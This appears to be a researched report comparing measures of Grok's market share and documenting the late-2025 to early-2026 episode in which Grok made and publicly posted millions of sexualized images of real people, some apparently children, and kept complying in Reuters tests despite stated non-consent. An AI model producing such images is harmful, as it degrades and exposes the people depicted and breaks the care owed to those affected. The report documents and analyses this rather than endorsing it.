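Because of this double counting, an app can gain market share without taking users from its rivals. Suppose ten people use ChatGPT every day and no one uses any other chatbot. If five of them start using Grok every day as well, Grok's share rises from zero to 33% and ChatGPT's falls from 100% to 67%, although ChatGPT still has all ten users.

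ChatGPT's audience probably grew over the year, even though Reuters wrote that its share had "slumped". Apptopia estimated that the chatbot app market expanded by 152% between January 2025 and January 2026. If that refers to daily users, ChatGPT had about 65% more of them than a year before, and Grok had about 24 times as many, from a very low starting point.

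## Comparing the rank with other measures of size

In early 2026, Grok ranked third by website visits and by daily app users. It ranked fourth or fifth in counts of people, mainly because Copilot had more users. SpaceX's own count, about 117 million monthly users at the end of March, is the best evidence of Grok's absolute size. However, it includes use inside X, so it can't be compared directly with the two rankings.

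### SpaceX's own count

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, reports that Grok and X together had about 520 million monthly users at the end of 2025, of whom about 89 million used "Grok's AI features". On 31 March 2026, the figures were about 550 million and 117 million.

SpaceX defines monthly users as those who "interacted with Grok or X through web browsers or mobile applications at least once" in the 30 days up to the date of the count. It includes only people with a registered account and uses sign-in data to avoid counting anyone twice for using both services. It identifies Grok's users by "the source of their server requests".

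Suppose Ana reads X every day but never uses Grok, while Ben asks Grok one question inside X that month. Carla uses Grok's app daily and has no X account, and Dan uses Grok's website without registering. SpaceX would count three monthly users (Ana, Ben and Carla), but not Dan. It would count Ben and Carla equally as users of Grok's AI features, even though Ben asked one question and Carla used the app every day.

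The filing's glossary doesn't define "AI features", so it's unclear which actions inside X count as using Grok. SpaceX's totals also combine use inside X with use of Grok's own app and website. Similarweb's estimate for the app, just over 60 million monthly users in January, is about half of SpaceX's March count. The difference isn't the number of people who use Grok only inside X, because some people use its website and Similarweb counts devices rather than registered users.

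SpaceX describes its monthly count as an estimate that may still contain some duplicates. The count may also include bots, because the monthly users are among 1.3 billion accounts active over twelve months, and SpaceX warns that some of those accounts may be fake or spam.

The number of Grok users rose by 31% in three months, while the combined number of X and Grok users rose by 6%. The totals don't show whether the extra 28 million Grok users were new to both services or were X users who tried a Grok feature for the first time.

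Social Media Today (2026) read the 550 million as X's users alone and concluded that about 21% of X's users were using Grok. But both the 550 million and the count of Grok users can include people like Carla, who use Grok but not X, so the 21% is a share of the combined Grok and X audience. Elsewhere in the filing, SpaceX also misleadingly calls the 550 million "monthly active AI users across Grok and X", although about 433 million of them had not used Grok's AI features.

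In November, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) repeated the count, which was by then more than seven months old.

### People who pay for Grok

SpaceX had about 6.3 million paying subscribers on 31 March, of whom 1.9 million had a Grok plan and 4.4 million paid for X. Counting all 6.3 million for Grok would give it more than three times its actual number of direct subscribers. Social Media Today separated the two groups correctly.

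Some X plans include premium access to Grok, so more than 1.9 million people probably had paid access of some kind. The subscriber totals don't show how many X subscribers used that access or wanted it.

Grok's subscribers roughly doubled from 0.9 million at the end of 2025, while X's rose from 4.1 million to 4.4 million. Part of Grok's increase may come from SuperGrok Lite, a basic-access plan that SpaceX lists for March but not for December.

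The 1.9 million subscribers equal about 1.6% of the people who used Grok's AI features in March. By comparison, *ChatGPT’s market share goes below 50% for the first time* (Sunil, 2026) reports that 13% of Claude's users paid for a plan. The article uses data from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, and the 13% appears to be for the US only. Grok's percentage is also lower because SpaceX's user count includes people who tried Grok once inside X.

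### Sensor Tower's monthly users

Sensor Tower estimated in its 2026 report that ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users worldwide, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. At the end of May, the three had market shares of 46%, 27.7% and 10.3%. Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek and Meta AI each had less than 5%. Grok was therefore fourth at best, though Sunil does not rank the four smaller services.

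These numbers also set a rough upper limit on Grok's users. Dividing each leading chatbot's users by its share gives almost the same total every time:

- ChatGPT: 1.1 billion ÷ 0.46 = 2.39 billion
- Gemini: 662 million ÷ 0.277 = 2.39 billion
- Claude: 245 million ÷ 0.103 = 2.38 billion

So the shares are very probably percentages of all the chatbots' monthly users added together. Five percent of that total is about 120 million, so Sensor Tower put Grok below that number. SpaceX's figure of 117 million would be 4.9%, just under the limit. This supports SpaceX's figure only weakly, because Sensor Tower's estimate could be much lower and may not include use inside X.

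Sensor Tower also estimated that the top three assistants took 89% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps, leaving 11% for Grok and the rest combined. In April and May, Grok's monthly users were down 5% from the previous quarter, and its downloads were down 22% from a year earlier, according to Barchart's *Why Grok Could Be a Reason to Stay Away* (2026). SpaceX's March count may therefore be close to a peak.

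### Comscore's US visitors

Comscore (2026), which measures online audiences, ranked seven chatbots by how many people in the US visited them on a desktop computer in March. ChatGPT had 33.86 million visitors, Gemini 10.66 million, Copilot 5.02 million and Claude 2.66 million. Grok was fifth with 1.65 million, well ahead of DeepSeek and Perplexity.

Comscore also published each chatbot's growth since February, so the February ranking can be calculated. Grok had grown by 9.9%, from about 1.50 million visitors, and Claude by 130.1%, from about 1.16 million. Copilot already had about 3.5 million in February. Grok was therefore fourth that month, and it lost a place in March even though it gained visitors.

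*Consumer AI Chatbots Keep Climbing in March* (Blakely, 2026) reports that about 44.4 million people visited at least one AI chatbot on a desktop computer in March. Adding together the visitors to each of the seven chatbots gives 54.6 million, because people who used more than one are counted more than once. Grok therefore reached 3.7% of the people who visited a chatbot, but its share of the combined total was 3.0%.

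Comscore's ranking for phones is less useful here because it doesn't include Grok. *AI Assistants Head into 2026 on a High Note* (Comscore, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and Meta for December 2025, with Meta last at 1.3 million mobile visitors that month. Apptopia's data imply that more than a million Americans opened Grok's app on an average day that winter, so it is more likely that Comscore didn't count Grok than that it found fewer than 1.3 million users in a month.

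### Grok's rank on each measure

Pew Research Center's February survey placed Copilot and Meta AI ahead of Grok. It is the best evidence on Copilot and Meta AI use because it covers people who use them inside other products. Grok had 8% and Claude 6%, close enough that their order is uncertain. Among adults under 30, Claude was slightly ahead of Grok, at 10% to 9%, and Grok was sixth.

The table sets these results beside the two headline rankings.

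| Source | Date (2026) | Place | What is counted | Comparison set | Grok's rank and figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb, from Mordi | January | World | Website visits | Seven chatbot sites | 3rd, 314 million |
| Apptopia | January | US | Daily app users | Seven apps, without Meta AI | 3rd, 15.2% |
| Reuters, from Apptopia | January | US | Daily app users | Probably ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok only | 3rd of three, 17.8% |
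| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | US | Adults who ever use it | Seven chatbots | 5th, 8% |
| Comscore, calculated from March | February | US | Monthly desktop visitors | Seven chatbots | 4th, 1.50 million |
| Comscore | March | US | Monthly desktop visitors | Seven chatbots | 5th, 1.65 million |
| SpaceX | 31 March | World | Registered monthly users, including inside X | Grok alone | No rank, 117 million |
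| Sensor Tower, from Sunil | End of May | World | Monthly users | AI assistants | 4th or lower, under 5% |
| Similarweb, from PPC Land (2026) | 26 May | World | Website visits | Seven chatbot sites and "other" | 5th, 2.8% |
| Graphite, from EconoTimes | September | Apparently world | Web and app sessions | Six chatbots | Rank not given, under 10% |

Some of the differences are due to time. Claude grew quickly after January, so Grok's lower places in March and May don't show that the January rankings were wrong. The February results are close enough to January to be a fairer test, and Copilot was ahead of Grok in both.

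Copilot's rank depends heavily on the measure used. Grok had about three times Copilot's share of web traffic in January and about 50% more daily app users. But Copilot had more than twice as many desktop visitors in February, and more than twice as many people told Pew that they used it. This is probably because Copilot comes with Windows and Office, so many people use it occasionally without opening its app or returning often to its website. Whether Grok was third in the US therefore depends on whether an occasional Copilot user counts as much as a daily Grok user.

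### How the unit changes ChatGPT's share

Even ChatGPT, the clear leader, has very different shares on different measures. Apptopia gave it 42% of US daily app users in February, and Sensor Tower gave it 46% of monthly users worldwide in May. In Comscore's March ranking, its 33.86 million visitors were 62% of the sum of the seven chatbots' visitor counts.

Two other estimates of ChatGPT's share differ widely, even though both use Similarweb's data. PPC Land reported that ChatGPT had 52.7% of web visits worldwide on 26 May. In September, Graphite estimated that it had more than 81% of web and app sessions.

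Differences in which chatbots were counted explain very little of the gap. Graphite left out Copilot and the "other" category, but removing both from Similarweb's May figures raises ChatGPT's share only from 52.7% to 54.3%.

Most of the difference probably comes from counting app use. Graphite estimated 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, according to EconoTimes, but ChatGPT's website had 5.7 billion visits in January. Unless web traffic grew enormously between those months, about nine-tenths of the September sessions were in the app.

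For example, if chatbot A had 60 web visits and 540 app sessions, and chatbot B had 40 web visits and 60 app sessions, A's share would be 60% on the web but 86% (600 out of 700) when the firm added both together. The result also depends on how the firm defines an app session. If someone opens an app five times in an hour and the firm records five sessions, the app will look much busier than a website where the same behaviour counts as one visit.

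Some of the gap may reflect real growth. ChatGPT's sessions were mostly flat from July 2025 to June 2026 and then began to rise, so its share may have been lower in May than in September. EconoTimes gives no separate figure for Grok, which was among the rivals below 10%.

Whether a figure covers the US or the world doesn't always matter as much as what it measures. PPC Land reports that ChatGPT had about two-thirds of US chatbot web traffic in November 2025, almost the same as its worldwide share of 66.8% in December. The article gives no US web share for Grok, so it can't be used to confirm that Grok ranked third there.

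### A check on the absolute numbers

Apptopia's August brief put Meta AI at 2 million daily US users in July, with an 18% share. Dividing the users by the share gives about 11 million daily users for all the apps in Apptopia's set. The March figures for DeepSeek and Copilot also gave about 11 million, but the set did not yet include Meta AI. Because Apptopia rounds its figures, the July total could be anywhere from about 8 million to 14 million.

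Even 14 million looks low beside OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February. Each used ChatGPT on at least one day of the week, so it must have averaged at least 900 million divided by 7, or about 129 million, daily users. Apptopia's data for the same month imply that ChatGPT's app had about 4.4 million daily users in the US, 3.4% of that minimum.

OpenAI's count includes people who use the website, which explains part of the gap. But even if only half of the 129 million had opened the app, the US would have accounted for just 7% of those app users. In Pew's survey, 44% of US adults said they used ChatGPT, which is well over 100 million people. If Apptopia's estimate is right, fewer than one in 20 of them opened the app on an average day.

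Comscore's data make Apptopia's numbers look less extreme. Comscore estimated 34.5 million mobile visitors to ChatGPT in December, and Apptopia's data imply about 4.5 million daily app users in January. Both could be right if the average visitor used the app on about four days a month, though that seems low for the most popular chatbot.

However, Comscore's own visitor counts vary widely between publications. Its *Q1 2026 AI Intelligence Report* (2026) gives ChatGPT 87 million desktop visitors in March, more than two and a half times the 33.86 million in its chatbot ranking for the same month. The report gives Copilot 44 million and Gemini 30 million, compared with 5.02 million and 10.66 million in the ranking, so Copilot is second in the report but third in the ranking. The two publications must define the products or the audience differently.

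SpaceX's figure for Grok doesn't conflict with Apptopia's in the same way. If 117 million people each used Grok on at least one day in 30, it had an average of at least 3.9 million daily users worldwide. Apptopia's data imply that Grok's US app had about 1.5 million daily users in January. Users in other countries, on the website and on X could account for the difference, but the two figures measure things too different for either to confirm the other.

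Apptopia's shares are more trustworthy than its absolute numbers, because missing the same proportion of every app's users leaves the shares unchanged. But the shares are distorted if the proportion missed differs between apps. Suppose three apps have 50, 15 and 35 million users, and a firm detects 30% of the second app's users but only 20% of the others'. It would report 10, 4.5 and 7 million users, which raises the second app's share from 15% to 21%.

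Shares can therefore be wrong too. In Comscore's ranking, Copilot has about one visitor for every seven ChatGPT visitors, but in Comscore's quarterly report it has one for every two. Shares are safest for tracking one chatbot over time, using data from one firm with the same products in the total. SpaceX's count of Grok users is better than any outside estimate because SpaceX can see its own server records.

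## Establishing what happened with the sexualized images

From late December 2025, people on X used Grok's public account to undress or sexualize real people in photographs, some of them children. The account posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. X restricted the account on 8 January and again on 14 January, but Grok's app and website kept producing such images.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations that month. Ofcom's was still open in mid-October 2026, and the Commission's was still open in early December. No US authority blocked Grok in January, so X's own restrictions were the only measures that could have directly reduced Grok's use there.

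### From late December to mid-January

People had been misusing Grok in this way for months. In *Grok and @grok on X*, Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, traced the practice to June or July 2025. In August xAI added a "spicy mode" for sexual content, TechSpot reported. On 29 December X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs, according to an article on the news site Newswav.

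Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), Conger, Freedman and Thompson of The New York Times counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

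Some of the targets were influencers, musicians or actresses, and others appeared to be ordinary users of X. On 5 January one woman demanded that X delete a sexualized image of her and wrote that she had never given permission for it. By 7 January some users were adding Nazi symbols to the images, and Futurism reported that one of the women they targeted was a Jewish Holocaust survivor.

### How Grok differed from earlier tools

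Apps for undressing people in photographs have existed since about 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Someone who wanted such an image usually had to find a specialized app or website, then share the result somewhere else.

Grok removed both steps, because it was free until 8 January and built into a social network with hundreds of millions of users. Its account also published its answers by default, so a sexualized image could appear in reply to the victim's own post, where friends and strangers could see it. Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, told the Times that earlier tools "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

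Conger and colleagues compared Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos depicting 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. At the Times's estimated rate, Grok's account posted that many sexualized images of women about every five hours. A video takes more work to make than a single image, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast the images spread than of the harm each one did.

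### How many images there were

The Times obtained Grok's posts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images that contained women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. Journalists then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, most likely sexualized women.

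The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classified the sample with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). It counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images, or 65% of the sample, met this definition, which implies about 3 million in all.

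Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, examined a single 24-hour period in early January. She found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reported that she put the sexualized share of Grok's images at 85%. It is unclear how she decided which images qualified.

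| Estimate | Period covered | Images examined | What counted | Sexualized images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | Sexual images of women | At least 1.8 million (41%) | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 | Sexualized images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 3.0 million (65%) | 11,400 |
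| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | One day's posts | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | 160,000 (85%) | 6,700 |

The Times and the Center disagree less than their totals suggest. According to Newswav, almost 2 million of the Center's 3 million images showed women, close to the Times's minimum of 1.8 million. Most of the remaining difference comes from images of men, which the Times did not count.

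Oh's hourly figure is the lowest of the three, although her percentage is the highest. If 6,700 images were 85% of the total, Grok's account was posting about 7,900 images an hour. The Times's total works out to an average of about 20,000 an hour. Either Oh chose a quieter day or her data missed many of the posts. Her figure also can't be projected over the whole month, because X's first restriction sharply reduced the number of images on 8 January.

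With a random sample of 20,000 images, the Center's overall estimate has a margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images. Its estimate for children is much less certain because it rests on only 101 images that the Center judged likely to show children. Scaling those up gives about 23,000, but sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. Classification errors would widen that range. If 20 of the 101 people were really adults, the estimate would fall by about 4,600.

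*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates the finding by saying that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure is a central estimate, not a minimum. The Center's definition also includes swimwear, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

California's attorney general cited another analysis, in which more than half of 20,000 images made between Christmas and New Year showed people in minimal clothing. This is probably the study by the research group AI Forensics that Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* mentions. The Times's count shows that the 20,000 can only have been a sample, although the attorney general's office wrote as if they were all the images Grok made that week.

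These estimates count sexualized images, not specifically non-consensual ones. The researchers classified images by what they showed, which doesn't reveal whether the person in them had agreed or was real. Some users may have asked for pictures of themselves or of invented people, so the number of non-consensual images was probably somewhat lower than the totals.

All three estimates cover only images that Grok's account posted publicly on X. The xAI executive's claim of 6 billion images in 30 days works out to about 200 million a day, roughly 400 times as many as the account posted per day in early January. The two periods differ, and most of the 6 billion may have been harmless. But people could also make sexualized images privately in the app and on the website, and nobody outside xAI could count those.

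### What X and xAI restricted

The first apparent admission came from Grok's account, which posted that it had "identified lapses in safeguards" and was fixing them. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the post on 3 January. But a chatbot generated the text, so it is weak evidence of what xAI knew or was planning.

X's safety team responded the same day and held users responsible. It promised to remove illegal content, suspend accounts and work with the police but announced no change to Grok, Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported. Musk complained that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*.

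On 8 January (9 January in some reports), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell significantly, but subscribers could still undress people in images, and Futurism reported that Grok's website let anyone do so for free. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media (2026) called the paywall "a business model that puts profits ahead of kids' safety".

X's second restriction, on 14 January, applied to the images themselves. The company said Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, DW reported. X also stopped users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, but did not say which places. After that, Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikini images, though it still made some images of women in other close-fitting clothes. The new limits did not apply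 to Grok's app or website, according to Conger and colleagues.

Reuters tested what remained possible and published the results on 3 February as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Six male and three female reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another to Grok. They asked it for sexualized or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the full results:

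- In the first round, on 14–16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person.
- In the second round, on 27–28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%.
- ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests.

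Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the two rounds. With so few requests, the lower rate could easily be due to chance. The second round is the better evidence of what X's restrictions did not prevent, because it took place two weeks after X announced them. The test shows that Grok would still make such images, but not how often ordinary users asked for them. The reporters did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts.

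Common Sense Media's testers also found, on 15 January, that it was still relatively easy to get revealing deepfakes from Grok with a free account. They had also tested accounts set up as 13- to 17-year-olds and found that Grok's website didn't check ages and that its app relied on the age users gave. Torney called Grok "among the worst we've seen" of the chatbots the organization had assessed.

In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). This shows that the images were still available there, though some may have been made earlier.

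According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. xAI did not address Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies." In November 2026 the company, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that neither it nor explicit images of real people made without consent had any place in Grok. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the company also said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool. The record from January doesn't support the claim of prompt action very well, because X's first response changed nothing in Grok and its second left the feature available to anyone who paid.

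### Investigations in Britain and the EU

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. The act requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Three days later Ofcom (2026) called X's new restrictions "a welcome development" but kept the case open.

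Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), shows that Ofcom had narrowed the case by 14 October. It had found that users whose age had not been verified could sometimes access pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom set aside the duties specific to children without deciding whether X had met them. Ofcom is now focusing on illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material.

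As of that update, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision, and it must give X a chance to respond to one before making a final ruling. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

The investigation covers X rather than Grok's separate app and website. Ofcom has warned that current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Even a finding against X might therefore leave out the services that X's own restrictions also missed. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, is conducting a separate investigation, as the law firm CMS noted in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

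The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, as Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok, and whether it sent the required risk assessment before adding Grok's features to the platform. The Commission wrote in its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), that the risks "seem to have materialised". It had already ordered X to keep documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role*.

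Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided on 3 December. Her own review found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because each of its three variants is either part of X or a related system. This is her reply to the argument X could make that Grok is a separate service.

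*EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the European Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, after a two-year investigation, for breaches that included misleading blue checkmarks. The fine was not for the sexualized images. X is challenging it in court with the support of the US Justice Department. If the Grok case also takes two years, a decision would come in early 2028.

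An EU ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban is part of Article 5 of the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes the ban as covering systems made for that purpose and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent them from creating such material. The second category could include a general chatbot like Grok, but the ban came too late to apply to what happened in January.

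### Blocks in other countries

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January, and the Philippines also blocked it. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its restrictions, according to The Independent. TechSpot reported that France, India, Australia and Brazil were also investigating by early January. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites.

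### Legal action in the United States

California was the first state to act. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in mid-January and sent xAI a cease and desist letter on 16 January, giving the company five days to confirm what it was doing. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites state laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and unfair business practices. The letter was a demand, not a court order. The office said in early February that its investigation was still under way.

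Thirty-five attorneys general, from 31 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, also wrote to xAI, according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. They asked the company to make sure Grok could no longer produce such images, to delete the existing ones, to act against the users responsible, and to let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content.

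The letter said the federal Take It Down Act would require platforms to honor removal requests starting in May 2026. The law might not cover most of the images, though. The Independent says it could cover full nudity and explicit sex acts, whereas many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis or underwear.

In March, the City of Baltimore (2026) filed the first government lawsuit among these cases, under its consumer protection ordinance. It argued that the companies' published rules against non-consensual sexual content were deceptive because Grok was producing such content. Baltimore asked for civil penalties and a court order to stop the alleged violations.

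Virginia and Oregon, which had both signed the joint letter, sued on 23 November under their own consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that X misled the public in January by announcing safeguards while the app and website could still create the images. It wants the companies to give up any profits from the violations and pay $2,500 for each willful one. If the state proved 10,000 willful violations, for example, the penalties would come to $25 million.

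Both states rely heavily on news reports about Grok, as Rankin notes, so their complaints are not independent evidence of how many images there were. But Virginia's claim about the app and website matches what the Times and Reuters found. The two cases had just begun in December.

Individuals have also sued xAI, including Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. She filed her suit in New York in January, alleging that Grok had generated sexually explicit images of her without her consent. Delouya and Gold report in *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images* that she sued after the company announced its second set of restrictions. SpaceX later listed the legal claims over Grok among the risks for investors.

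In July xAI sued one of its users for the first time, accusing a man in South Carolina of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was at the same time defending itself against suits that argued the company was responsible for what Grok made. A court could hold both the user and the company liable.

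### What could have reduced use in the US

X's restrictions of 8 and 14 January applied in the US, but only to image features on X. Neither headline figure counts use of Grok on X, so the restrictions could not directly lower either one. They may even have sent some people to Grok's app and website, where the restrictions did not apply.

The foreign blocks could have lowered Similarweb's worldwide count slightly, but not Apptopia's US share. American officials had sent letters and opened investigations but had not restricted access. Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that Grok was still operating in the US with limited government intervention. The Take It Down Act's removal rules and the lawsuits by Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon came after the January figures.

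Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X's app from their stores. Removing an app stops new downloads but leaves it working on phones that already have it. Both stores still offered Grok's own app when Common Sense Media published its assessment at the end of January. It was listed as 13 and over in Apple's store and "Teen" in Google's.

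## Working out why Grok grew

Grok grew for several reasons, and the published figures aren't enough to rank them with confidence. X gave it a first audience, new models and companion characters coincided with jumps in 2025, and image-making and sexual content account for much of its heaviest use. In January 2026 the app's growth sped up sharply, while visits to the website rose at close to their earlier pace. The scandal may well explain part of the app's extra growth, but it coincided with a new image-editing feature and the New Year, and the available data can't separate their effects.

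### Promotion through X

Nate Elliott, an analyst at EMARKETER, told Reuters he suspected that cross-promotion with X was the biggest reason for Grok's growth. The best evidence for his view is the app's US launch in January 2025. X's staff promoted it heavily and sent users a notification, but xAI bought no advertising, according to Appfigures' *Elon's ChatGPT Competitor Finally Got Its Own App* (2025). Appfigures estimated 184,000 downloads from Apple's US store in the first week, compared with 96,000 for Claude's app. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all did better than Grok, but their owners had spent heavily on advertising.

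Promotion on X is a weaker explanation for the growth that resumed in October 2025. X had offered Grok inside its app since 2023, yet visits to Grok's website fell in the summer of 2025. Something else must have changed in the autumn, or X must have started promoting Grok more effectively.

Bundled subscriptions can't have supplied most of the users either. X had 4.1 million paying subscribers at the end of 2025, fewer than a tenth of the roughly 47 million people who used Grok's app in December. *X's Revenue Doubled When It Split Grok Into Its Own App* (Ariel) describes how Grok also got its own subscription in February 2025, so people no longer had to pay for X to get more of Grok. The Grok app earned an estimated $17 million in December, 17% more than in November.

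Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* tests the idea more directly. Over three quarters, the share of X's US app users who also used Grok rose from 2% to 5%, while the share of Grok's users who also used X fell from 63% to 46%.

These percentages let us estimate how much of the growth came from each group. Suppose X had 1,000 users throughout, and the number who also used Grok rose from 20 to 50. If those 20 were 63% of Grok's users, Grok had about 32 users at the start, and if the 50 were 46%, it had about 109 at the end. Grok gained about 77 users, of whom 30 also used X and 47 did not. By this estimate, people who used X's app supplied about two-fifths of Grok's growth in the US.

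Apptopia also found that fewer than 1% of sessions on X led straight to a session on Grok, though the proportion had doubled since December. Because X is much larger than Grok, even that small share could account for a significant part of Grok's use. If X had 1,000 sessions and Grok had 50, for example, 0.8% of X's sessions would be 8 sessions, or 16% of Grok's. The measure also doesn't count anyone who sees Grok's answers on X and downloads the app the next day.

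Almost half of Grok's US users still used X, so Apptopia went too far when it concluded that Grok doesn't depend on X "in any way". But X's audience was growing far too slowly to explain Grok's growth by itself. X's daily users in the US rose by 6% in the first quarter of 2026, while Grok's daily users worldwide rose by 56%.

The web figures also suggest that Grok grew outside X. Direct visits to Grok rose by about half between October and January, while the embedded visits that Mordi reported stayed roughly flat. X could still have sent people to the separate website, so the flat figure rules out only a sharp rise in embedded use on the web.

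### New models and features in 2025

Grok's first big jump followed the release of Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. If nearly all of the website's 51.5 million visits in February came in the 12 days from the release, the site averaged about 4.2 million a day in that period. The average rose to 6.5 million a day in March, so interest continued after the launch.

Grok 3 can't account for all of the growth, because Grok was also becoming a separate product that winter, with its own app and subscription. Some of the first visitors may have already used Grok on X.

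Visits then fell by 22% between March and June. Similarweb concluded that Grok attracted interest at launch but struggled to keep its users. A seasonal lull is unlikely to explain the whole period, because Claude's visits rose by 55% between March and September while Grok's fell by 13%.

The decline paused in July. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and companion characters on 14 July, and use of the app rose by nearly 40% that month, according to Moore and Zhao (2025), in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*. The most popular companion was Ani, an anime character with sexual settings. Noqta's *xAI's Grok Imagine Hits 1.2 Billion Videos in a Month* says xAI also released Grok Imagine, its tool for making images and short videos, in July. Because all three launches fell in the same month, the monthly total can't show which of them people came for.

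Web visits rose by 27% in July but fell again in August and September, although all three products were still available. New features could evidently bring people to the website without keeping them there.

Growth resumed in October. xAI had released Grok 4 Fast, a faster and cheaper model, in September, and it released Grok 4.1 in mid-November. Growth in monthly visits was almost the same in every month from October to January, which seems to rule out an effect from any one release. Some of that steadiness is due to November being a day shorter than October and December, so the table compares average visits per day. The February total comes from Panto, a software company that cites Similarweb.

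| Month | Growth in total visits | Growth in visits per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| November | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| December | 15.7% | 11.9% |
| January 2026 | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| February | −4.9% | 5.3% |

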